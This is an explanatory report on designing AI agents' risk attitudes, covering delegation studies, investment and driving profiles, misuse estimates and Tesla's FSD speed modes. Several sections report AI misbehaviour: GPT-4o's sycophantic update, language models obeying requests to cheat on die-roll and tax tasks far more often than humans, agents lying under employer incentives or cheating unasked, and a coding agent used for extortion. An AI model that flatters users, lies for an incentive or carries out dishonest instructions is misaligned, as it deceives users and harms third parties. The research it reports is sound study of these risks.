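The bold portfolio turns £50 into either £67.28 or £12.60 in a week. Its average is £49.05, but the formula values it at only £27.50. Repeating the calculation for both kinds of investor gives these values for £50 after one week:

| Investor | Cautious portfolio | Middle portfolio | Bold portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
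| Fairly cautious | £45.27 | £44.77 | £27.50 |
| Fairly bold | £45.52 | £46.07 | £47.26 |

Every figure is below £50 because even the safe asset loses a tenth of its value each week. A cautious investor loses 50p from getting the middle portfolio but almost £18 from getting the bold one. A bold investor loses £1.74 from getting the cautious portfolio. In this market, most of the gain from matching comes from keeping cautious people out of very bold portfolios, and finer adjustment adds little. Real markets are less extreme, so the differences would be smaller, but small mismatches would still tend to cost far less than large ones.

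### What people hand over and what they keep

Outside investing, researchers have mostly asked how much people want an agent to do, not how much risk it should take. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each judged nine tasks from a set of 45, such as booking travel, managing money and coping with distress. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. Full delegation was most popular for communication (25.3%) and least popular for mental health and emotional support (10.0%).

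Respondents trusted a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and trusted an AI agent alone somewhat less (3.02). Wheeler and colleagues also asked an open question about how the AI should carry out the task. Of the usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI doing the work itself, and only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. People may take that right for granted until an agent does something unexpected.

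In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. When it emailed a professor without showing them the message first, their average trust was 3.10 out of 5 and their average wish for it to ask first was 4.65. On the other four tasks, average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95, and the wish for it to ask first was between 2.40 and 2.85. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have stopped for a review.

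Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", because most of the students thought the email was adequate or good. But the email task also got the lowest score for success, so the email's quality may explain part of the distrust. Either way, the students wanted a say over a particular action they could not undo, and a setting for their general attitude to risk would not have given them that.

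*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a similar result from a negotiation experiment. People who had tried an AI as an adviser, a coach and a delegate that acted for them preferred the adviser, and gave trust and control among their reasons. If people mainly want to make the final decision, an agent with an ordinary risk attitude could satisfy many of them by consulting them well.

### Whether people prefer agents that share their attitude

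Earlier findings cited in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* give some general support to the idea that people have more trust in agents whose personality, values and style of work resemble their own. People also seem to like having their own AI representative. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants rated a process that gave each of them one at 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for a single AI serving everyone. They rated discussing the matter themselves higher still, at 7.6. But these agents represented opinions about policy, and nobody stood to lose money from a risky choice.

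There is less evidence about risk itself. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023), 409 participants, most of them students in Pisa, traded on an artificial stock market for one week alone and one week with an algorithm, then chose whether to keep the algorithm for a third week. Most declined. Participants were more likely to keep an algorithm they could override, but how closely it matched their own way of trading had no consistent effect. Many participants sold winning stocks too early and held losing ones too long, so an algorithm that matched them perfectly would have copied that mistake. However, the experiment varied trading strategy and did not test whether people want an agent with their own appetite for risk.

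People may not recognise which AI agent best matches their preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), each participant chose between an agent that had learned from their choices and one that followed their written instructions. About 82% picked the agent they expected to match their preferences at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

Few studies have directly tested whether people are happier with an AI agent that shares their risk attitude, and none shows that they are happier when the agent handles their real money or messages. The experiment needed is simple. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression* describes one in which people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with a bold agent and with a cautious one. The researchers then check whether the difference in how people judge the two agents depends on the players' own attitudes to risk. A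 developer could run the same comparison with a travel or investment agent.

### Cars that drive like their owners

Researchers have studied this question longest in automated driving. In a 2017 study by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, participants tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, contrary to the common assumption that drivers want a car that matches their own style. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than that.

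Later work only partly supports this result. *MAVERIC* (2023), which proposes a car that can drive more or less aggressively than its user, cites one study in which aggressive drivers preferred a defensive style even more strongly than others did. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) still says that people tend to prefer their own style, and warns that passengers can feel unsafe in a technically safe car that drives differently than they do. But in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator experiment on a car's position in its lane, only some people preferred their own style, while most preferred a passive style that adjusted to oncoming traffic.

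Driving style also reflects comfort and habit, so it is an imperfect guide to risk attitudes. Even so, this work shows that how people act, how they think they act and how they want someone else to act for them can differ, which is a problem for any proxy agent. An agent that copied a fast driver's behaviour exactly might be too bold for that same person as a passenger. Deference could then mean driving more gently than the user does, which would also benefit nearby cyclists.

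### Why satisfaction scores can mislead

A developer who asks users whether they are happy, instead of solving these puzzles, may partly be measuring luck. In Gaudeul and Giannetti's market, the best possible strategy was right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing, so participants could hardly tell good advice from luck over a single week. Whether they kept the algorithm depended mainly on how well they had done with it and without it, so a bold agent will look excellent to users whose gambles have paid off so far.

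Impressions of an AI also carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next, although its real accuracy differed between tasks. A high score for an investment agent may partly reflect how well the same assistant writes letters.

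Flattery is another difficulty. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their ideas too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In May OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained on, and that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

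Experiments suggest that this was more than one company's accident. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. Participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the quarrel. Wheeler and colleagues cite related research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic, especially towards vulnerable users.

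An agent can defer to a user on risk without flattering them. If a user wants to put $10,000 on a bet with a one-in-four chance of paying, a deferential agent can place the bet while telling the user that it will probably lose. The agent has adopted the user's willingness to gamble but kept its own estimate of the odds. A flattering agent would call the bet clever, and the user might well rate it higher at the time.

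### What to measure instead

Developers would get better measures by asking users about the agent after things have gone wrong and once they understand what it does, starting with whether they regret the decision after a loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result the agent could tell the user, for example, that the outcome had a 20% chance, and ask whether they still want decisions like that. Some regret follows any loss, so a developer should randomly give some users a matched agent and others a standard one, then compare people who suffered similar losses. If matching helps, users with matched agents should be more willing to stand by the decision. Asking after wins is also useful, since a client whose adviser gambled and won may still object to the gamble.

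Informed endorsement means users approve of a risk setting after seeing what it does over many decisions. For a travel agent, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose publishing figures such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Someone who had asked for a bold agent might reconsider after seeing how many flights are missed, while Pat might still choose the three-hour wait.

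A developer should also check whether the agent matches the user as well as the user thinks. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) includes a plan for such a check because, according to its subtitle, people may overtrust an agent they help design. An interviewer asks each person how well their agent represents them, then compares the agent's answers to survey questions with the person's own.

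Continued use is the easiest measure to collect, but people keep many services out of habit. In Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment, almost nobody whose algorithm invested by default ended up entirely in the safe asset, yet only 56% of that group visited the trading page in the last week. Staying invested often required no decision. A developer would learn more by occasionally asking users whether to keep or change their risk setting, particularly after a loss, and making both choices equally easy.

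## Estimate how reckless users would misuse a deferential agent

A developer needs a separate estimate of how much harm an agent does to other people, because asking users whether they like the agent doesn't measure it. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that most users won't be trying to do anything bad, which seems right. But deference can increase the harm done by a reckless minority in several ways, and overlooking one of them could make the estimate many times too low.

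### How deference adds to the harm

Reckless people will tend to choose the most deferential agent. Suppose 100,000 people use driving agents and 1,000 of them (1%) are reckless. If one developer offers full deference and attracts 10,000 customers, including 800 of the reckless ones, then 8% of its customers are reckless, and an estimate that assumed 1% would be eight times too low. But some of the 800 would have driven just as dangerously with another agent or by hand, and deference adds only the harm they would not otherwise have done.

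A human assistant also acts as a check on the person giving orders. A secretary told to send an email accusing a bookkeeper of fraud can object, soften the wording or wait until morning to send it. An agent that copies its user's appetite for risk will do none of this unless the developer builds it in.

A risk setting can also let users avoid saying what they want done. Few passengers would tell a car to speed past a school, but moving a slider towards "fast" might have the same effect, and the passenger could then say, perhaps sincerely, that they never asked the car to speed.

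Agents also let one person act many times. If each risky action has a probability $p$ of seriously harming someone, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a risky action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming someone. A person who takes that risk by hand 250 times a year has about a 2.5% chance of causing serious harm. If an agent takes the same risk for them 25,000 times, the chance rises to about 92%, even though the person is no more willing to take risks than before.

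Bold agents can also pressure cautious people to take more risks. Suppose builders use agents to bid for repair jobs, customers always take the earliest finishing date, and 5% of the agents promise dates that leave no time for safety checks. If ten agents bid for each job, there is a 40% chance that at least one will promise such a date. Cautious builders will lose those jobs unless they skip the checks too, so a small minority of agents can change how the whole trade works. The pressure will fade if bold builders pay for their own accidents and go out of business, but not if tenants and neighbours bear the cost.

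### Thirteen experiments on delegated cheating

The best evidence on vague instructions and missing refusals concerns cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a summary of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

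In most of the experiments, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result, and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if it lands on 2, report 2." Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were always accurate, sometimes inflated or always six. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit." The second experiment, with 801 people, was the same except that participants could choose whether to use the program. The results were very similar:

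| How participants reported | Share who were honest | 95% confidence interval, first experiment | 95% confidence interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing examples | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The figure for goals needs some care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But they didn't turn it at random. Of those who chose a dishonest position, at least a third chose maximum profit, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they changed the labels at the ends of the dial.

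This finding is uncomfortable for anyone designing a risk setting, because a slider from "cautious" to "bold" similarly lets the user choose a general direction and leaves the agent to work out what to do.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people seek out tools that make cheating comfortable. In the second experiment, Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when they could use examples or goals, but about half delegated whatever the method. But each person chose only between one method and doing the job themselves. In a supplementary study, people picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. So publishing the track record of each agent on a menu, otherwise a good way to inform users, would also help reckless users find the one they want.

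### Who follows a dishonest instruction

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a large language model. The writers judged that about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, while independent human raters put the figure at 40%. Some writers hinted at cheating and others asked outright, including one who told the agent to "please cheat for the maximum." Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who hinted, asking the agent to do the right thing but adding that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

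People did not ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the machines were much more likely to comply. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer of the request wanted. They still followed only 42% of the requests for full cheating, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, while OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 93%. In a later test of four models, Meta's Llama 3.3 followed 79%, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98%.

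The researchers repeated the study with a tax task, in which cheating cost somebody else money. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The 695 people whose instructions the researchers analysed wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

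Of the 1,390 instructions, 145 asked the agent to declare no income. Human agents obeyed 26% of these and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. Both declared the full income 35% of the time, but humans declared part of it in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4. A human assistant may therefore protect third parties more by doing a milder version of what the client asked than by refusing.

Köbis and colleagues also warn that even if people ask machines for no more cheating than they ask of humans, there will be more cheating overall if they delegate more often. They add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which might offset this. People may also delegate less than the researchers fear. In both the die-roll and the tax study, 74% of those who had tried delegating said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

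### General reminders and specific prohibitions

The experimenters used three kinds of message to try to stop the models from cheating. A general one reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A more specific one added that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strongest was a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either at the end of the user's instruction or in the system prompt, a business's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see.

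Overall, the messages reduced cheating, but much of the reduction came from GPT-4, which mostly reported honestly after any of them. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's instruction. The flat prohibition in that position also worked best in the tax task, where the specific reminder made no clear difference when it was in the system prompt.

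A user who wants to cheat won't add the prohibition, so the developer would have to attach it automatically. The prohibition also has to name the forbidden act, which is easy for a die roll, but nobody can list every reckless thing an agent with an email account and a budget might do. Köbis and colleagues describe the most effective method as the least scalable.

### How newer models respond to harmful requests

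Newer models have replaced all four that Köbis and colleagues tested, and no direct repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The closest test is *KnownLieBench*, a benchmark from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). It puts 18 models in the role of a customer-service agent whose employer would rather not give a customer what it owes. The researchers first check that the model knows what the customer is entitled to, then separate the lies it tells because of the incentive alone from those it tells on explicit instruction. Model families differed substantially in how often they lied because of the incentive alone. Models also differ widely in how often they cheat when nobody asks them to. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did.

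Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 went along with system prompts telling it to state low-harm falsehoods more often than other recent Claude models did. Misreporting a die roll for a few cents might well count as low-harm, so we can't safely assume that newer models would do better in the original experiment.

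Developers have published more about plainly malicious requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests, running each one ten times without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The model refused 90.3% of the time, and it helped with 98.4% of requests that were sensitive but allowed. When it had control of a computer, it refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, refused the malicious coding requests less often (83.6%) but refused more of the harmful computer tasks (93.75%), so a model can't be described by a single refusal rate.

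Persistence matters even more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares six models in two kinds of test. In the first, the model takes over partway through a fixed scenario, at a point where the next step could be harmful. The models took the harmful step in 0% to 7.3% of cases. In the second, another AI system interacts with the model throughout the scenario, and the models did something harmful in 14.5% to 47.0% of cases. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in 0.9% of cases in the first test and 47.0% in the second. Yet *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports that the same model refused 95.5% of requests from AgentHarm, a standard set of harmful tasks for agents. A developer who used only fixed tests could badly underestimate how much harm a determined user could get the agent to do.

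OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as requests to help commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also trained it so that the company can make it refuse more when a user shows signs of being high-risk. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates in its tests do not represent average use, because the company deliberately chose difficult cases. Multiplying these rates by the number of users would therefore give a meaningless total.

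These tests also leave out most reckless use. They mainly measure whether a model will help with something clearly wrong, but a reckless user's request usually sounds ordinary. A developer could test for reckless use by giving an agent the same simulated job under a cautious user's risk setting and a bold user's, then comparing the danger to third parties.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

Company reports show that some people misuse agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and attempts to influence public opinion. In its article on the report, CyberScoop wrote that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers used to have over lone criminals.

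heise's *Threat report* describes an older case in which a single criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

These reports are of limited help in estimating reckless use. A company can report only the misuse it detects, and calculating a rate from those cases would also require knowing how many people used the product and how much misuse went undetected. The people in these cases also meant to do harm, and reports on cybercrime are unlikely to include people who are merely reckless, such as someone whose car drives a little too fast every morning.

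### Cheating, gambling and recklessness

These experiments measured what people will do for money when nobody stops them, not how they feel about risk, so they don't show that the people who cheated were reckless. Reporting ten sixes guaranteed a gain of 25 cents, and the payoffs in the tax task included no fine for getting caught. Even the most risk-averse person had a reason to cheat.

Some of the findings may still apply here. The die-roll task has predicted dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging and deceptive selling, and a vague setting could plausibly make it easier to ask for dangerous driving as well as for a false report. But Köbis and colleagues did not establish why vague instructions led to more cheating. They suggest that people want to avoid the moral discomfort of asking outright, but they found no clear pattern when they measured guilt and related feelings.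 People may also be much less willing to risk a stranger's life than to take 25 cents from a research budget.

A taste for gambling is no better as a measure of recklessness. Choosing the riskier of two lotteries with one's own winnings harms no one else, and someone who enjoys it may still be a careful driver. A cautious person can also be dangerous, like the passenger who dreads being late. So applying the 6–15% share of risk-seekers in Holt and Laury's lotteries to a million users would not show that 60,000 to 150,000 of them are reckless. To use risk attitudes in the estimate, a developer would need evidence that they predict harm to others in the agent's particular task.

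### Putting the estimate together

The added harm from deference depends on the number of users $N$, the share of them who are reckless $r$, the added chance $\Delta p$ that a reckless user seriously harms someone in a year, and the average size of that harm $L$:

$$\text{added harm per year} = N \times r \times \Delta p \times L$$

"Added" here means compared with what the same person would have done with a more restricted agent, another company's product or no agent at all. The numbers below are invented to show how the uncertainties in the parts multiply.

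| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who are reckless | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Added chance of serious harm per reckless user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average cost of a harm | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Added harms per year | 0.2 | 10 | 500 |
| Added cost per year | $10,000 | $2 million | $500 million |
| Added cost per user | 1 cent | $2 | $500 |

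None of the inputs looks absurd, but the highest total is 50,000 times the lowest. The inputs are probably related, since a very permissive product may attract both more reckless people and the most reckless of them. That makes them more likely to all be high at once than if they were unrelated. The average can also hide a rare disaster, so a developer should consider the worst single event separately.

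The added chance of harm is the hardest part to guess directly, but a developer can break it down. Let $a$ be the number of dangerous requests a reckless user makes in a year, $c_1$ the share that a deferential agent carries out, $c_0$ the share that a restricted agent carries out, and $h$ the chance that carrying one out seriously harms someone. When that chance is small,

$$\Delta p \approx a\,(c_1-c_0)\,h$$

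With 200 requests, shares of 90% and 40%, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm from each request, the added chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, as in the middle column. This assumes that users ask for the same things either way. If a vague risk setting led them to make 400 dangerous requests instead of 200, the added chance would rise to 2.8 in 1,000.

Data from the tax experiment show how an agent's compliance affects evasion. About 10% of instructions asked the agent to declare nothing. Human agents obeyed 26% of these and GPT-4 obeyed 61%, so about 2.7% of all instructions would lead to complete evasion with human agents and 6.4% with GPT-4. The same instructions would therefore produce more than twice as much complete evasion with GPT-4.

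A developer knows how many users it has, and it can estimate the cost of a car crash from accident and insurance records. The cost of an email that gets someone fired is harder to estimate. Researchers have measured compliance with malicious requests fairly well, but not with reckless ones. For AI agents, nobody has good measurements of how many users are reckless, how many dangerous requests they make or how often those requests end in harm.

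An ordinary trial would not fill these gaps. If a developer gave 50,000 random users a deferential agent and another 50,000 a restricted one, then in the middle case above it should expect only 0.5 more serious harms in the deferential group over a year. That is too few to detect, and the trial would expose strangers to danger without their consent. The developer would do better to start with simulations and then count near misses in ordinary use, such as hard braking, cancelled trades and emails followed by an apology. It would still have to learn how many near misses occur for each real harm. It would also need to give people like the bookkeeper and the cyclist a way to complain, because users have little reason to report the harm they do to others.

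## Choose how much control the user gets

A developer has to choose a design long before it has good data on how much users gain or how much harm reckless users cause. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs, starting with the one that leaves the developer the least control. They say the list is incomplete, and a product can combine several of the designs.

| Design | What the user sets | What the developer fixes | Reckless use it leaves open |
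|---|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | Everything about risk | Only how the agent learns | Any risk the user would take |
| Deference with limits | Anything inside the limits | The limits | Risks just inside the limits |
| Partly adjustable default | A shift away from the default | The default and the largest shift | Whatever the largest shift allows |
| Calibration to a demographic group | Nothing | The groups and a profile for each | Risks typical of a bold group |
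| Menu of fixed profiles | Which profile to use | What each profile does | Whatever the boldest profile does |
| Profiles fixed by domain and stakes | Only which task to hand over | A profile for each kind of task and size of stake | Splitting or disguising a task |
| One fixed profile | Nothing | The profile | Dangerous requests that the profile accepts |

The order of the rows matches the developer's level of control more closely than the user's. Users have no say when the agent copies the average for their age and sex, but they can choose from the menu in the next row.

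### Agents that learn from their user

Pure deference gives each user a proxy agent, which predicts the risks the user would take and acts accordingly. If its predictions are good, Pat and Matt will both reach the airport when they like to. But an equally accurate self-driving car will go 20 mph over the limit if its owner habitually does. Accurate prediction is also hardest where it matters most. A car may have recorded thousands of its owner's journeys on dry roads and none on ice, so on the first icy morning its prediction of how much risk the owner would take is a guess.

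Deference with limits works the same way, except that the developer rules out risk attitudes it considers unreasonable. Most users don't want settings near the limit, so they lose little satisfaction. Reckless users will choose settings just inside it. If 1,000 drivers want to go 30 mph over the speed limit and the car caps them at 10 over, the developer will have 1,000 cars going 10 over.

Ruling out attitudes can also fail to prevent dangerous actions. Even if a developer forbids every risk-seeking attitude, a risk-neutral agent that treats money as utility would still stake all its user's savings on a 51% chance of doubling them, because the bet is worth 2% more on average than keeping the money. The developer therefore has to limit some actions as well as attitudes.

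In the third design, the agent starts from a default and moves part of the way towards its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral agent that becomes slightly risk-averse after working with a risk-averse person. A developer could do this with the exponent $k$ that the agent applies to probabilities, moving it some fraction $w$ of the distance from the default to the user:

$$k_{\text{agent}} = k_{\text{default}} + w\,(k_{\text{user}} - k_{\text{default}})$$

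Suppose the default exponent is 1, the user squares probabilities (an exponent of 2), and the agent moves a quarter of the way towards the user, to 1.25. The user would decline the earlier coin bet on 200 or −100, but the agent values it at about +26 and accepts. It would have to move about 59% of the way to decline the bet. A user could correct such an agent for weeks and still see it accept bets they would decline.

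The developer can set different limits in each direction, for example by letting the agent become as cautious as the user wants but only slightly bolder than its default. That would limit reckless use while still satisfying the risk-averse majority. But many people never change a default, so it will determine how much risk the agent takes for most users.

### Calibrating to a demographic group

An agent can also start from what people like its user tend to choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of making agents more cautious for women, because some studies have found women more risk-averse on average, though they also cite Nelson, who is sceptical of this. They add that tall people and people with highly educated parents tend to be more risk-averse. But the German survey they cite, by Dohmen and colleagues, found both groups more willing to take risks, so a developer who relied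 on the claim would adjust those users' agents in the wrong direction.

This design is appealing because it works from the first day and requires nothing from the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise two ethical objections to it. First, stereotyping people fails to treat them as individuals, which would be objectionable even if the averages were accurate. Second, the averages will be wrong for many people, and these errors will benefit some groups more than others.

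To illustrate the second objection, suppose 60% of women and 45% of men would choose a conservative portfolio, everyone else would choose a moderate one, and there are equal numbers of women and men. Giving everyone the conservative portfolio mismatches 47.5% of people. Giving women the conservative one and men the moderate one lowers that to 42.5%, but every mismatched woman now takes less risk than she wants, and every mismatched man takes more. In the Schwab comparison, a woman who wanted the moderate portfolio would have ended up with about $287,000 less for each $10,000 invested because of what other women tend to prefer.

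Asking people which portfolio they want would prevent most of these mismatches, and a developer who could have asked has a poor excuse for guessing from someone's sex. Giving everyone the same default isn't neutral either, since the moderate portfolio would mismatch 60% of women and only 45% of men. Group defaults can also seem to confirm themselves. If women stay in the cautious portfolios they started with, next year's data will show that women hold cautious portfolios.

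Group calibration has a further fault when other people share the danger. If young men on average like to drive fast, a car calibrated to that average will also drive fast for careful young men, exposing strangers to a risk that nobody in the car asked for.

### Investment portfolios as a menu

A menu lets the user pick a risk profile, so the agent doesn't have to guess one. The full Schwab comparison gives hypothetical results for three portfolios. The last row below is calculated from the largest losses.

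| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Annual return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Volatility (standard deviation of returns) | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Gain needed to recover from that loss | 16% | 48% | 80% |

Each step up in risk adds more loss for each extra point of return. Moving from conservative to moderate adds 1.3 percentage points of return a year and 18.3 points to the largest loss, or about 14 points of loss for each point of return. Moving from moderate to aggressive adds about 20 points of loss for each point of return.

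None of the options is all stocks or all bonds. Based on the trend in the table, a saver who wanted all stocks but has to settle for 80% gives up perhaps half a percentage point of return a year. That is a small sacrifice for a rule that protects people from the deepest losses, though some savers would gladly have taken the extra risk.

A menu can satisfy most people without matching anyone exactly. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that three portfolios capture every investor, but the earlier calculation from Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment suggests that getting the neighbouring portfolio usually leaves an investor only slightly worse off. A menu can also have more than three options. For a travel agent, Clatterbuck and colleagues sketch five profiles, which would get people to the airport anywhere from six hours to one hour before an international flight.

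The portfolio menu leaves little room for reckless use, because the saver bears most of the loss. Its weakness is that savers have to trust the numbers. At 8.1% a year, $10,000 grows to about $333,000 in 45 years, but the Schwab table gives $389,519, which would take about 47 years. Either the table's dates or its figures are slightly off, and few savers would notice.

### Tesla's speed profiles

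Tesla offers drivers a menu of settings that affect the risk to strangers as well as to themselves. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads while the driver watches, ready to take over. An earlier version of the system's manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, listed three profiles called Chill, Standard and Hurry. Drivers could also set the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit.

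In 2025 Tesla removed that speed setting and increased the number of profiles to five. According to the current Tesla manual, Sloth drives at or below the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lanes, while Standard follows the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still, with even more lane changes.

The manual gives no top speed for Mad Max. Soon after the mode's release in October 2025, Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relayed reports from the news site Electrek of Teslas driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. On a 20-mile stretch with a 65 mph limit, going 15 over saves about three and a half minutes and increases braking distance by about half. According to MotorBiscuit, Tesla reposted a driver's comment that "If you are running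 late, this is the mode for you."

Tesla has also made the default more cautious. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that new owners now start in Sloth instead of Standard, and suggests that this calms nervous beginners and doesn't hurt Tesla's standing with regulators. But the default protects people only until the driver changes it. Tesla keeps the last profile selected for the next drive, so someone who picks Mad Max when running late one morning will start the next drive in it too.

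Schwab shows savers what each option returned and how much it lost, but Tesla describes its driving profiles in words like "faster" and "more frequent," with no crash rates, fines or minutes saved. These descriptions can go out of date because Tesla changes what the profiles do when it updates the software. In August 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that some owners found Standard too fast while others found Mad Max driving below the speed limit (*特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, 2026). After one update, a reviewer at Teslarati complained of large gaps between neighbouring profiles, and of abrupt braking when switching from Mad Max to Hurry.

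The profiles also control both speed and driving style, but many owners wanted to set the speed themselves and leave the style to the profile, according to 凤凰网. Some take over from the software because its speed is wrong. Drivers also pay any speeding fines. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has all but ruled out bringing back the speed setting, which he calls an "anti pattern."

### What regulators have done about Mad Max

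The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was already investigating the software when Mad Max appeared. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) describes the inquiry, which opened on 7 October 2025 and covered about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency had 58 reports of incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA wanted to know whether drivers had enough warning and time to step in.

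Later that month, after drivers posted about Mad Max on social media, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about it. The agency added that the "human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws (Shepardson, 2025). That treats how aggressively the car drives as the driver's choice, although the driver only chose a label and Tesla decided how fast a car with that label would go.

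NHTSA's later *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, lists violations such as those involving red lights, wrong-way driving, misuse of lanes and railway crossings, but not speeding. It requires Tesla to supply 33 details about each incident, such as the software version and the car's speed at the first alert. The selected speed profile is not among them, although it would help to show whether cars break more laws in bolder profiles.

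NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer part of the letter. In March it stepped up a separate investigation, covering 3.2 million vehicles, into whether the software detects when its view is impaired (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In October it began to review a petition about speeding, but it concerns Tesla's roughly 1,000 Robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos, and no crashes were reported. None of these steps restricted Mad Max.

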